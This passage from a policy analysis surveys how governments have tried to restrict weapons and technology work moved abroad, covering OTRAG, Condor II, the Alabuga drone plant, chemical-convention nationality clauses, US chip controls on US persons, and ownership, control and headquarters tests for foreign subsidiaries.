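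The West German government had some legal options, though none was simple. The 1954 promise could have covered rocket units made in West Germany, but only if the government accepted that a satellite launcher was a missile. The Foreign Trade Act of 1961 was more promising because it allowed the government to restrict exports that might seriously disturb foreign relations. Officials could have used it to require a licence for each shipment of rocket parts or technical data. Parliament could also have changed the tax rules that attracted investors. In public, the government mostly replied that OTRAG was a private, civilian business. It may have been cautious partly because a ban would have looked like an admission that the Soviet accusation was true.

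Foreign governments had more success with Mobutu. Rebels based in Angola had invaded Shaba in 1977 and 1978, and Mobutu needed foreign troops to drive them out. A quieter border mattered more to Zaire than the rent from a rocket company, and Mobutu ended the launches in 1979.

OTRAG then moved to Sabha in the Libyan desert, where it resumed testing in 1981. This was worse for the governments that had complained about Zaire, because Muammar Gaddafi wanted missiles and had oil money to pay for them. The company withdrew after further protests, reportedly leaving equipment with the Libyans. It made its eighteenth and last flight from a Swedish range in September 1983, having never reached orbit.

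### Condor II and the Consen companies

Argentina's first Condor was a research rocket of little military value, developed from the 1970s with contract work by the West German aerospace company MBB. After losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, the Argentine air force wanted a ballistic missile but could not afford one. Egypt wanted missiles to match Israel's, and Iraq, then at war with Iran, wanted to hit targets far beyond its border. By 1985 the three countries were working together. Argentina provided engineers and a plant near Córdoba, Egypt helped to obtain technology, and Iraq provided much of the money. They aimed for a range of 1,000 kilometres, though UN inspectors later estimated the missile's range at 620 to 750 kilometres.

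No treaty forbade any of them to build such a missile. The relevant restrictions were the export laws of the countries that had the technology, and the partners used a group of European companies called Consen to get around these. Consen had offices in Switzerland and Monaco, among other places, and employed former MBB engineers. One affiliate could sign a contract while another hired the staff and a third bought components, so no government's licensing office saw the whole project. West German export law then dealt mainly with goods leaving the country, so it largely did not cover a West German engineer working in Argentina for a foreign employer. West Germany tightened the law after German firms helped to build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya.

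In April 1987 seven industrial countries, including the United States, West Germany and Italy, announced the Missile Technology Control Regime. Members agreed to a strong presumption against exporting complete rockets that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, or the plants to make them, and to license many components case by case. The regime is not a treaty and has no inspectors. Each member applies the guidelines through its own export law, so it did not need the consent of Argentina, Egypt or Iraq. Switzerland was an obvious gap until it joined in 1992.

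The project became much harder to deny in June 1988, when US customs agents arrested Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born rocket engineer living in California, over an attempt to ship missile materials to Egypt. Because Helmy and the goods were both in the United States, the American authorities could act without claiming extraterritorial jurisdiction. The investigation led to the office of Egypt's defence minister, whom President Hosni Mubarak removed in April 1989. Egypt, which received about two billion dollars a year in American aid, left the project.

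Argentina held out longer because its air force was proud of the missile. President Carlos Menem, who took office in July 1989 during hyperinflation, needed foreign credit and wanted close relations with Washington. His government formally cancelled Condor II in 1991 and transferred its facilities to a new civilian space agency. It later handed over the remaining missile parts to be destroyed and joined the control regime in 1993.

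Iraq had spent heavily on its version, the Badr-2000, but had not finished the factories it needed to mass-produce the missile. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and sent inspectors to enforce the ban.

Supplier controls probably deserve much of the credit. The partners depended on materials and equipment they could not make, and these became harder to buy after 1987. But the engineers had already been working for several years by then, and controls on goods could not undo what they had taught. Argentina could have kept its programme in storage, but dismantled it more because of American pressure than because of these controls.

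### Iranian drones made at Yelabuga

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian one-way attack drone, which flies to a target up to about 2,500 kilometres away and explodes on it. Russia began firing these drones at Ukrainian cities in the autumn of 2022. It soon arranged to make them under the name Geran-2 in the Alabuga special economic zone, near Yelabuga in Tatarstan, where production started in 2023.

Neither country's law forbade the work at home, but the European Union imposed sanctions on the drone's designer, Shahed Aviation Industries, in October 2022, and the United States and Canada followed in November. These sanctions block the company's assets and forbid people under the sanctioning states' jurisdiction from trading with it. They also make it risky for others to deal with the company.

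Until October 2023, UN Security Council Resolution 2231 also required the Council's approval for transfers of missile-related technology from Iran. Western governments said this covered the drones, but Russia and Iran rejected the accusation. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought back older UN sanctions that ban all Iranian arms exports. Russia treats their return as void and, as a permanent member of the Council, can veto any new measure to enforce them.

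Russia, as the host, paid for the move. The price in leaked documents was about $193,000 per drone, several times the usual estimates of $10,000 to $50,000 for making one in Russia. The documents also describe a larger deal, worth about $1.75 billion, for 6,000 drones and the technology to build them. According to reports based on leaked files, Russia paid partly in gold, which avoids banks that enforce sanctions. Staff papers used the word "boats" for the drones. The factory recruited students, some of them minors, and young women from Africa, many of whom had answered advertisements for a work-study programme.

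In June 2023 the US government published a satellite image of the site, and the press published the leaked documents that summer. Exposure of the plan led to more sanctions on the zone and on companies connected with it, but did not interrupt production. Ukraine first attacked the zone with long-range drones in April 2024.

By September 2026 the Alabuga site was still growing. *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) reported new production halls on satellite images and described drones that use Chinese parts. According to NV's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show*, the German newspaper *Bild* found that the site was expanding by more than 1,000 hectares for factories, warehouses and transport links. Some of the building is a response to Ukrainian attacks. NV's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* reported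 underground workshops of about 42,000 square metres.

Future output is harder to judge. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) described leaked papers from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. The plant could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output by 78% by 2029, which implies a starting level of about 36,000 a year. That is the increase the carbon fibre would allow, and Russia would still need enough engines, electronics and workers to achieve it. All these reports come from Ukrainian outlets, but satellite images make the evidence for the construction fairly strong.

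Iran matters much less to the programme than it did in 2023. Russian factories have taken over nearly all stages of production and changed the design, so new sanctions on Iran would do little to stop them.

### Why hosts agreed and what changed their minds

Money played a part in every case, but hosts that took part mainly for money were weakly committed. Zaire received rent and some prestige from OTRAG but gave them up within about three years. The Netherlands earned only modest business from IvS, but it never had to choose between that business and something it valued more. The Dutch government would probably have reconsidered if Britain had pressed hard in the 1920s.

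Technology was a stronger motive. Argentina and Egypt could not buy a long-range missile, but the partnership offered them the means to make one. Russia paid Iran far more than the cost of a drone because it was also buying the ability to produce its own. As such a host learns, it becomes harder to influence, even for its original partner. Iran, for example, could have stopped deliveries to Russia in 2023, but it can't take back the design.

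Hosts were least willing to give in to outside pressure when they shared a rival with their partner. The Soviet Union and Weimar Germany both wanted to overturn the settlement in eastern Europe, and Russia and Iran both regard the United States as an adversary. Such a host has little to lose from Western disapproval because its relations with the West are already bad. Iraq had a similar reason to persist with its missile, and stopped only after a military defeat.

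Pressure on the home government achieved the least in these cases. The Weimar government was protecting the submarine work, the West German government said that OTRAG was none of its business, and Iran's government was the seller. Pressure had the best chance of working on West Germany, because it had courts, export licences and allies whose opinion it cared about. But it did not close the gaps in its export law in time to stop OTRAG or the engineers who worked for Consen.

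The effect of pressure on suppliers depended on how many there were. Condor II needed specialised materials from a few countries, most of which joined the control regime. The drones use many ordinary commercial components, and Chinese firms sell parts that Western companies are not allowed to sell. Sanctions may have raised Russia's costs and caused delays, but they have not prevented a large expansion of production.

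Pressure on the host produced the clearest results, in Zaire, Egypt and Argentina. All three needed a peaceful border, aid or credit from the governments that were objecting or from those governments' allies. But the developer could look for another host, and OTRAG found one in Libya within about two years. The Condor engineers had fewer places to go, because Washington was pressing Egypt and Argentina while the main suppliers were refusing parts to all three partners.

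## Nationals abroad under the chemical and biological weapons conventions

A government can make rules for its citizens abroad even if it has no influence over the host country. Article 179 of the Treaty of Versailles was an attempt at this. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is stronger, requiring each member state to write the treaty's bans into its criminal law and apply that law to its nationals everywhere. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no such clause. Since 2022 the United States has used similar rules based on nationality to stop Americans from supporting advanced chip plants in China.

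### The two texts compared

Article VII(1) of the chemical convention imposes three duties on each state. Under (a), it must prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning people and companies, on its territory or elsewhere under its jurisdiction from doing anything the convention forbids to states, and it must back the ban with criminal penalties. Under (b), it must not permit forbidden activity in any place under its control, which would include land its army occupies. Under (c), it must extend its criminal law to forbidden activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality".

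Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, making, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons, and helping anyone else to do so. If a chemist from a member state designs a reactor for a weapons plant in a non-party state, the chemist's own country must treat that as a crime, even if the host government ordered the plant. A rule like this would have settled the argument about the German gas trials at Tomka.

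Part (c) does not mention companies, although part (a) does. *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), an annual report by the OPCW, the body that administers the convention, makes the same distinction. It describes the basic prohibitions as binding natural and legal persons, but the duty to legislate for conduct abroad as covering only natural persons. Governments probably left companies out because many states did not hold companies criminally liable at the time, and because states disagree about what gives a company its nationality. Part (c) would therefore not cover a company from a member state that ran a weapons plant abroad, but it would cover the company's managers if they were nationals of a member state.

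Article IV of the biological convention obliges each state to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of biological weapons within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere.

| Matter | Chemical convention, Article VII | Biological convention, Article IV |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the state's territory | Must prohibit it, with criminal penalties | Must prohibit and prevent it; no mention of criminal penalties |
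| Places abroad under its jurisdiction or control | Covered by (a) and (b) | Covered |
| Its citizens elsewhere | Must extend criminal law to them | Not mentioned |
| Its companies elsewhere | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Legal help to other members | Required by VII(2) | Not mentioned |

Member states have not treated it as settled whether Article IV covers citizens abroad. Arguably it does, because a state has jurisdiction to make rules for its nationals wherever they are, so their work is in a sense "under its jurisdiction". But in treaties of that period the phrase usually referred to places such as ships, aircraft and dependent territories.

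### Attempts to fill the gap in the biological convention

Members of the biological convention meet about every five years to review it. In 1991 they invited each state to consider applying its measures to acts by its nationals anywhere, "if constitutionally possible". By 2011 the equivalent passage also mentioned companies. These declarations help lawyers interpret the treaty, but an invitation qualified in this way is hard to read as a duty. If members had thought Article IV already required such laws, they would have had no reason to make them depend on each country's constitution.

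UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds all UN members, including those outside the two conventions. It requires them to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover accomplices and financiers.

The resolution leaves two gaps for work done abroad. It does not require states to apply these laws to their citizens in other countries. It also defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. This definition covers a trader who sells toxins to a terrorist group but probably not a biologist employed by a foreign defence ministry, which is the closer parallel to Lipetsk or Condor II.

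Some national laws go further. In the United States, section 175 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to develop or possess biological weapons or knowingly help a foreign state to do so, and it applies abroad to offences by or against US nationals. Section 229 does much the same for chemical weapons. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 had no clause on nationals abroad until 2001, when Parliament added one after the September 11 attacks that covers both citizens and companies incorporated in the United Kingdom. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 covered both from the start, which is more than Article VII(1)(c) requires.

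By 31 July 2025, according to the OPCW overview, 132 of the chemical convention's 193 members had reported criminal laws that fully covered their nationals abroad, and another nine had reported partial coverage. The other 52 had reported neither, nearly three decades after the convention took effect. The number with full coverage had grown by only ten since 2013, from 122.

Even these figures may overstate what members have done, because governments report on themselves. The OPCW received 136 replies for the 2025 edition and generally reused the previous entry for states that did not reply. The biological convention has only a small support unit and no comparable inspectorate to collect such reports.

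### The Rabta plant and the German reforms

In the mid-1980s Libya began building a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, southwest of Tripoli. The main supplier was Imhausen-Chemie, a West German company in Lahr headed by Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen. An Iraqi businessman, Ihsan Barbouti, organised much of the work through his own companies. Officially, the project was a pharmaceutical factory in Hong Kong called Pharma 150, and equipment left Germany with documents that concealed its real destination. Engineers at Salzgitter, a state-owned West German company, drew up plans for the supposed Hong Kong factory.

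American officials raised the plant with the West German government in 1988. Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government at first said it had no evidence against German firms. On 1 January 1989 the *New York Times* named Imhausen, and within weeks the government had to admit to parliament that its intelligence service had been sending reports about Rabta for years.

Investigators searched the company and arrested Hippenstiel-Imhausen that May. In June 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced him to five years in prison for export and tax offences. It did not convict him of helping to make chemical weapons, because West German law had no offence that suitably covered helping a plant in Libya.

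Libya gave no help, but the prosecutors did not need it because so much of the work had happened in Germany. They could seize drawings, invoices, shipping papers and tax records there, and the defendant confessed. American intelligence had started the affair, but an intelligence report or satellite photograph cannot by itself prove who signed a false export declaration. The prosecutors would have had a much weaker case against an engineer who had moved to Libya and worked there with equipment from elsewhere.

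Parliament dealt with that possibility in 1990 by amending the War Weapons Control Act to make it a crime to develop, produce, trade in or promote chemical or biological weapons, with a minimum sentence of two years. The new offences applied to Germans abroad regardless of local law, if they held German identity papers or would have needed them had they lived in Germany. A change to the foreign trade law let the government restrict what Germans did abroad in connection with weapons. Other reforms around the same time required exporters to get licences for unlisted goods if they knew of a weapons use, and gave customs investigators more staff and powers.

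Germany had a nationality clause more than two years before the chemical convention opened for signature. The clause came too late to stop Libya from making mustard gas at its Rabta plant, which it closed in 1990. After joining the convention in 2004, Libya declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas.

### Frans van Anraat

During the Iran-Iraq war of 1980 to 1988, the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol. The chemical is ordinarily used in inks and textile dyeing, but one further reaction turns it into mustard gas. Van Anraat bought it mainly from American and Japanese suppliers and shipped it through European ports, using a company in Switzerland and misstating the cargo's destination. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian troops and towns, and against its own Kurdish citizens, including at Halabja in March 1988.

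Italian police arrested van Anraat in Milan in January 1989 at the request of the United States, where customs officers had traced some of the shipments to a factory in Baltimore. An Italian court released him, and he fled to Iraq before the extradition case ended. He lived in Baghdad under an Iraqi name for 14 years. The Dutch government could not arrest him there, and the Iraqi government had good reason to protect a former supplier.

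He returned to the Netherlands in 2003 because the American invasion had made Baghdad unsafe for him. In interviews with Dutch journalists he admitted the sales but denied responsibility for the attacks. Police arrested him in December 2004.

Prosecutors could not use the chemical convention, because it took effect in 1997, long after the last shipment, and criminal law does not apply retroactively. They instead charged him with complicity in genocide and in war crimes, so they had to prove that Iraq had committed those crimes with gas made from his chemical and that he had known what it was for. Under a modern law based on Article VII, prosecutors would not need to prove that an attack took place, because transferring the chemical for use in weapons would be enough.

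The evidence came from many countries. Dutch investigators drew on US customs files and on shipping and payment records. In the 1990s, UN weapons inspectors had collected information on Iraq's purchases, which helped show how much of the chemical came from van Anraat. Survivors in Iraq and Iran described the attacks, and medical and chemical experts connected their injuries to mustard gas. Much of this evidence was available only because Saddam Hussein's government had fallen and the new Iraqi authorities cooperated.

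In December 2005 the district court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide, since it could not establish that he had known of any intent to destroy the Kurds as a group. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007. In 2009 the Supreme Court reduced it by six months because the proceedings had lasted too long.

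The conviction shows that a state can punish a citizen for work done largely through foreign companies and ports. But it came more than 17 years after the Halabja attack, and only after the defendant had voluntarily returned to the Netherlands. If he had stayed in a country that refused to extradite him, even a perfectly drafted nationality clause would have made no difference. The threat of prosecution may deter other suppliers, particularly those who want to return home, but it is a slow way to stop a shipment and would be even less suited to stopping a training run that lasts a few weeks.

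### Americans in Chinese chip plants

American export controls mostly depend on the origin of goods, but the controls on "US persons" also cover goods with no American content if an American is involved. These controls first covered weapons of mass destruction. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers US export controls, extended them to foreign military intelligence. The current text, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (as of August 2026), still bans US persons from supporting chemical or biological weapons work anywhere in the world. "Support" includes any employment that the person knows may assist such work. Another clause requires a licence to help build a complete plant for certain chemical weapons ingredients in most countries, which is roughly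 what Imhausen did at Rabta.

In October 2022 the bureau applied these controls to chips. It told US persons that they needed a licence to ship foreign-made items to Chinese plants that make advanced chips, to help ship them, or to service equipment there. The bureau reasoned that such work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. The rule, designed for people who help to build nerve gas plants, therefore also covered a US person who repaired a Japanese etching machine at an advanced chip plant in Wuhan.

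The term "US person" includes US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders), companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. An American citizen in Shanghai is therefore a US person, and so is a Chinese citizen working in California, until they leave the country.

Gordon (2022) estimated in Fortune that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives, some of whom might have to choose between their job and their citizenship. Many had worked in the American chip industry, become US citizens and then returned to China for senior posts, a career path Cao describes in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle*.

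Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, told its US staff to stop serving any customers in China while it worked out which plants the rule covered. The order included green-card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States, according to the email that TechCentral quoted. Mezha reported that the Chinese equipment maker Naura had suspended its American employees. TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* reported that Yangtze Memory, China's largest maker of flash memory, asked its US citizens and green-card holders to leave, and that Washington later let some Americans stay in their jobs at Chinese chip companies.

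This was much faster than either weapons prosecution, and the government did not have to bring a case first. The companies had a lot to lose. ASML, for example, depends on American components and has large operations in the United States. Individuals faced up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation, and many had families or property in America. The rule was vaguely worded and a mistake would have been expensive, so the companies stopped more work than it required.

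The effect on Chinese chipmaking is harder to judge, because the United States restricted equipment at the same time. Losing experienced engineers and foreign maintenance crews must have slowed some plants. But advanced production continued, and by 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre processors for Huawei phones.

The bureau narrowed the rule in October 2023. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the aim was to keep American help out of advanced Chinese plants without "unintended impacts". The text in force in August 2026 exempts clerical work, such as arranging a shipment that someone else has approved. It also exempts Americans who work for a company headquartered in the United States or a listed friendly country, unless a company from China or another arms-embargoed country owns most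 of it. The rule therefore no longer stops an American at ASML from servicing a machine in China, though Dutch and other US controls may still apply. An American doing the same job for a Chinese company needs a licence, which the bureau will normally refuse.

The chip rule now depends on the employer's headquarters as well as the engineer's nationality. A proposal to broaden the US-persons control has made little progress. In July 2024 the bureau proposed, in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), extending it to cover support for foreign militaries and military production in general. Two years later the regulation still covered only military intelligence, weapons of mass destruction and chips. Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November 2026 rule on rented AI chips includes none to the US-persons control.

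A rule proposed in October 2026, the Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), would also require US persons to report some investments in foreign technology companies and would forbid others. But the chip rule does not prevent an American from joining a Chinese AI company and training a large commercial model there. The general ban on support would apply only if the American knew that the work might assist a weapons programme or military intelligence.

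### Dual nationals, new citizens and mixed teams

If a person is a national of two members of the chemical convention, both would have to apply their criminal law to that person. This can be difficult in practice because many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. If a Dutch-Iraqi chemist went to work in Iraq, the Netherlands could charge the chemist but might have to rely on Iraq to hold the trial. The US rule also applies to American citizens who hold another passport. China does not recognise dual nationality, so Chinese-born engineers who become American normally lose their Chinese citizenship and must give up their American citizenship to regain it.

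Gerald Yin, the head of the Shanghai equipment maker AMEC, appears to have given up his US citizenship. Caixin Global's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) found that the company's annual report for 2022 listed him as a US citizen and the one for 2024 as Chinese. Giving up citizenship does not cancel liability for earlier acts, but a former American outside the United States is no longer a US person. Nationality is therefore a weak basis for a restriction that one country imposes alone, at least for people willing to settle elsewhere for good. The chemical convention is harder to escape by changing nationality because nearly every country belongs to it. A Dutch chemist who became German would move from one member's criminal law to another's. To escape, the chemist would need the nationality of one of the few non-members, such as Egypt or North Korea, or of a member that has not passed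 the necessary laws.

In a team with one American member, only the American needs a licence under the chip rule. AMEC seems to have adjusted in this way with two other US citizens. Shen reports in *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside* that they gave up their positions as "core technical personnel", officially for personal reasons, but remained employees. How much a team loses depends on what the covered member does. An American accountant can stay, but an American manager who authorises shipments needs a licence even without entering the plant. Under the chemical convention the whole team is at risk, because nearly all of its members will be nationals of a state that has to prohibit the work.

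A firm with only foreign staff is the hardest case. If a state banned its citizens from taking part in large training runs, a developer there could open a foreign office and hire local engineers, who would not be breaking the law. The state could still prosecute any of its citizens at headquarters who ordered or paid for the run, if the law covered directing the work as well as doing it. But if the developer also put foreign managers in charge, the state would have nobody to prosecute on the basis of nationality, even if the company's owners never left home. To cover the run, the state would need a rule that applied to the company itself.

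## Foreign subsidiaries: tests of ownership, control and headquarters

Under international law, a company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, whoever owns its shares. This default favours a developer that moves a training run to a foreign subsidiary. Governments have looked beyond the place of incorporation for two purposes. Since the 1960s the United States has tried to give orders to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and more recently it has restricted sales to the foreign subsidiaries of companies it distrusts, many of them Chinese.

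### Incorporation as the default

Barcelona Traction, Light and Power ran electricity and tram services in Catalonia. Its founders had incorporated it in Toronto in 1911, and Belgian investors came to own most of the shares. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, Belgium brought a claim against Spain on behalf of the shareholders. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim in February 1970. The court reasoned that Spain had acted against the company, so only the company's own state could protect it. That state was Canada, where the company was incorporated and had its registered office.

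Strictly, the judgment settles only which state may bring a claim for an injured company, not which states may regulate it. Governments have still cited it on regulation, usually when they wanted another government not to regulate a local company.

### American orders to French and Dutch subsidiaries

In late 1964 the trailer maker Fruehauf-France agreed to supply 60 trailers to the French truck company Berliet, which planned to export them to China. Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned about two-thirds of Fruehauf-France, and US law then banned nearly all trade with China. The US Treasury ordered the American parent to have its subsidiary cancel the contract. Berliet refused to agree to the cancellation and threatened to claim more than five million francs in damages.

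The French directors, a minority on the board, went to court. A commercial court appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and deliver the trailers. The Paris appeal court upheld the appointment in May 1965, reasoning that cancellation would ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work. The Treasury then dropped the matter because the parent no longer had the power to stop the delivery.

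A much larger dispute arose in 1982 over oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union. European companies had contracts to equip a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States stopped American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 President Reagan extended the ban to foreign companies that were owned or controlled by Americans or that made equipment under American licences. The European Community protested in August, citing the Barcelona Traction judgment to argue that a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office.

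France ordered Dresser-France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver the compressors it had built for the pipeline. After it delivered them, the US government barred it from receiving American goods and technology. Its parent company also cut off its access to a technical database in Pittsburgh.

Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company whose ultimate parent was in Houston, sold 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, to a French buyer for use in the Soviet Union. It then refused to deliver them because of the US embargo. On 17 September 1982 the president of the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver or pay 10,000 guilders a day. The judge held that Sensor was Dutch because it was incorporated and managed in the Netherlands, and that a 1956 treaty with the United States supported this. The judge also held that neither the protective principle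 nor the effects principle justified applying the embargo to Sensor, since the sale did not directly threaten US security or cause direct harm on US territory. Reagan lifted the embargo that November.

French and Dutch courts could override US orders because the factories, goods and managers were in France and the Netherlands. A host government could likewise override an order to stop a training run in a subsidiary's data centre. But an AI subsidiary would probably depend on its parent more than Fruehauf-France did. The parent can withdraw code, model weights and remote engineers within minutes, much as Dresser's parent closed the database, so an order to the parent might stop a run before a foreign judge had heard the case.

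### Three ways to classify a subsidiary

An ownership test treats a company as restricted when restricted parties own a stated share of it. The best-known example is the 50% rule of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions for the US Treasury. OFAC blocks the property of the people and companies on its sanctions list, which means Americans must freeze it and may not deal in it. The 50% rule extends this to any company in which blocked parties together own at least half, directly or through other companies. According to the law firm Davis Polk, OFAC has applied this interpretation since at least 2008. A company that a blocked person controls with a smaller stake is not itself blocked under the published rule, although OFAC can add it to the list by name.

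A control test depends on who directs the company, whatever share they own. The European Union uses both control and ownership tests when it freezes assets. Its guidance to member states lists signs of control, such as the power to appoint or remove most of the board, the right to use the company's assets as one's own, and a dominant influence under a contract. Someone who deals with the company can try to show that the money will not reach the sanctioned person.

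The United States also uses a control test in its rules on Cuba and Iran, but there the test is whether Americans control the company. The Cuban rules bind any company, wherever organised, that Americans own or control. Since 2012 the Iranian rules have covered a foreign company if an American holds at least half its equity or a majority of its board seats, or otherwise directs its actions, policies or personnel decisions. If the foreign company breaches the Iranian rules, its American parent is liable for the penalties. The Cuban rules have continued to cause conflicts like the one over Fruehauf. In 1997 Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary took Cuban-made pyjamas off its shelves, then put them back because Canadian law forbade it to comply with the American embargo.

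A headquarters test treats a company as belonging to the country where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. US controls on AI chips have used this test since November 2023, and the November 2026 US rule on rented chips also uses it. Regulators do not have to list the companies it covers. A subsidiary in Singapore or Dubai falls under the test if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

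Sales restrictions avoid part of the legal difficulty in the Fruehauf and Sensor cases. In 1965 the Treasury was in effect telling a French company what to do. Chip controls mainly specify which customers a seller needs a licence to supply, and they use a customer's ownership or headquarters to classify it. The United States still needs a basis for regulating the seller, often the chip's American origin.

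### The same three companies under each test

Suppose that three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, want to buy restricted American AI chips. All three are incorporated and managed in Singapore. "Listed" firms are those on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a special licence. All the listed firms in this example are Chinese. The ownership column assumes that the Affiliates Rule, the Commerce Department's version of the 50% rule, is in force.

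| Company | Ownership test | Control test | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: two listed firms hold 30% and 25% | Restricted, because the stakes add up to 55% | Escapes, unless the two firms direct it together | Probably escapes, because no single firm is its parent |
| Birch: a listed firm holds 49% and may appoint the board | Escapes | Restricted | Unclear; depends on whether the listed firm counts as its parent |
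| Cedar: an unlisted Beijing company owns all of it | Escapes, because its owner is not listed | Escapes, because nobody listed controls it | Restricted |

The EU applies ownership and control tests together, so its sanctions would cover both Alder and Birch if it had sanctioned their shareholders. Neither test would cover Cedar, because its parent is not on any list. Cedar's structure is the easiest for an ordinary Chinese AI company to set up, which probably explains why the United States added a headquarters test for chips.

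Some corporate structures escape restriction under all three tests. For example, a listed firm could hold 49% of a company while founders living in Singapore hold the rest, choose the board and run the business from there. The listed firm might still influence the company through loans, supply contracts or technical help.

Chains of companies produce odder results. The Affiliates Rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), gives an example in which two listed firms own 35% and 15% of Company C, which owns 50% of Company D. C is restricted because the two stakes add up to 50%, and D is restricted because C owns half of it. The listed firms' economic share of D is only half of 50%, or 25%. A company half-owned by D would also be restricted, although the listed firms' share of it would be 12.5%.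 Birch is not restricted, even though a listed firm owns 49% of it and chooses its directors.

Under an ownership test, an exporter can calculate a percentage if it can find out who the shareholders are. A control test is harder to apply, because evidence of control often lies in private agreements and family relationships, and reasonable people can read it differently. In October 2023 the English Court of Appeal remarked, in a case about a Russian bank, that the wording of Britain's control test might make President Putin the controller of every company in Russia. A High Court judge took a narrower view the next month. A headquarters is usually easy to find, but a headquarters test covers harmless subsidiaries as well as dangerous ones, and a company can move its headquarters, as the Chinese-founded AI company Manus did.

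### The suspension of the Affiliates Rule

Before September 2025, the Entity List covered a listed company and its branches, but not its "legally distinct" foreign subsidiaries. A listed company could register a new subsidiary and keep buying through it until officials found the subsidiary and listed it by name. BIS complained that this work took substantial effort and that new companies could still appear faster than it could list them.

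The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed firms, counting their stakes together. It did the same for foreign affiliates of firms on a separate list of military end users and of some parties under Treasury sanctions. If a buyer had more than one restricted owner, the strictest of the owners' restrictions applied.

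Much of the new work fell on exporters, who could no longer rely on checking a customer's name against a government list. If an exporter knew that a listed firm owned part of a customer but could not find out how much, it had to determine the share, obtain a licence or find an exemption before shipping. It could also be liable for a mistake even if it was not at fault. BIS treated a large minority stake or shared directors only as a "red flag", a warning to investigate further. BIS expected the Entity List part of the rule to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year, which seems low for a rule that covered the majority-owned foreign subsidiaries of every company on the list. Many exporters might have dropped such customers.

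*BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, by Egan, Fisch and colleagues, describes a temporary licence that exempted sales to or within specified allied countries, and sales to certain joint ventures with American or allied companies, from the Affiliates Rule. The rule applied in full to other affiliates, such as a wholly Chinese-owned subsidiary in a country outside the allied group. On 30 October 2025 the United States announced that it would suspend the rule as part of a trade deal, and China in return suspended new export controls on rare earths. The suspension began on 10 November and covered all affiliates, including those of Russian and other non-Chinese companies.

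BIS (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended. Days before that date, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end to 10 January 2027. According to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions research, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader agreement with China.

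Six weeks is too short a time to show whether the rule would have stopped much trade, but the suspension shows that a government may give up a subsidiary test for reasons unrelated to how well it works. For now the "legally distinct" standard applies again, with some limits. Kharon notes that BIS considers a sale through a subsidiary a likely violation if the subsidiary acts as an agent, front or shell for the listed company.

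### Owners who give up their shares on paper

Suppose Birch's listed shareholder had owned 60% of the company and transferred 11% to a friendly investor the week before it was listed. A strict percentage test would release Birch, because the shareholder would hold only 49%. OFAC has dealt with similar transfers by Russian oligarchs. Its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) gives the example of Vladimir Potanin, who transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, each for the benefit of one of his minor children. OFAC concluded that he kept an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from passing through US banks.

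The advisory lists warning signs, such as a transfer to relatives, a price no independent buyer would have agreed to, a transfer date close to the listing, or a former owner who still takes part in management. No single sign is decisive. OFAC fined the San Francisco investment firm GVA Capital about $216 million, partly for managing a sanctioned oligarch's investment through a nephew whom the firm knew to be a proxy.

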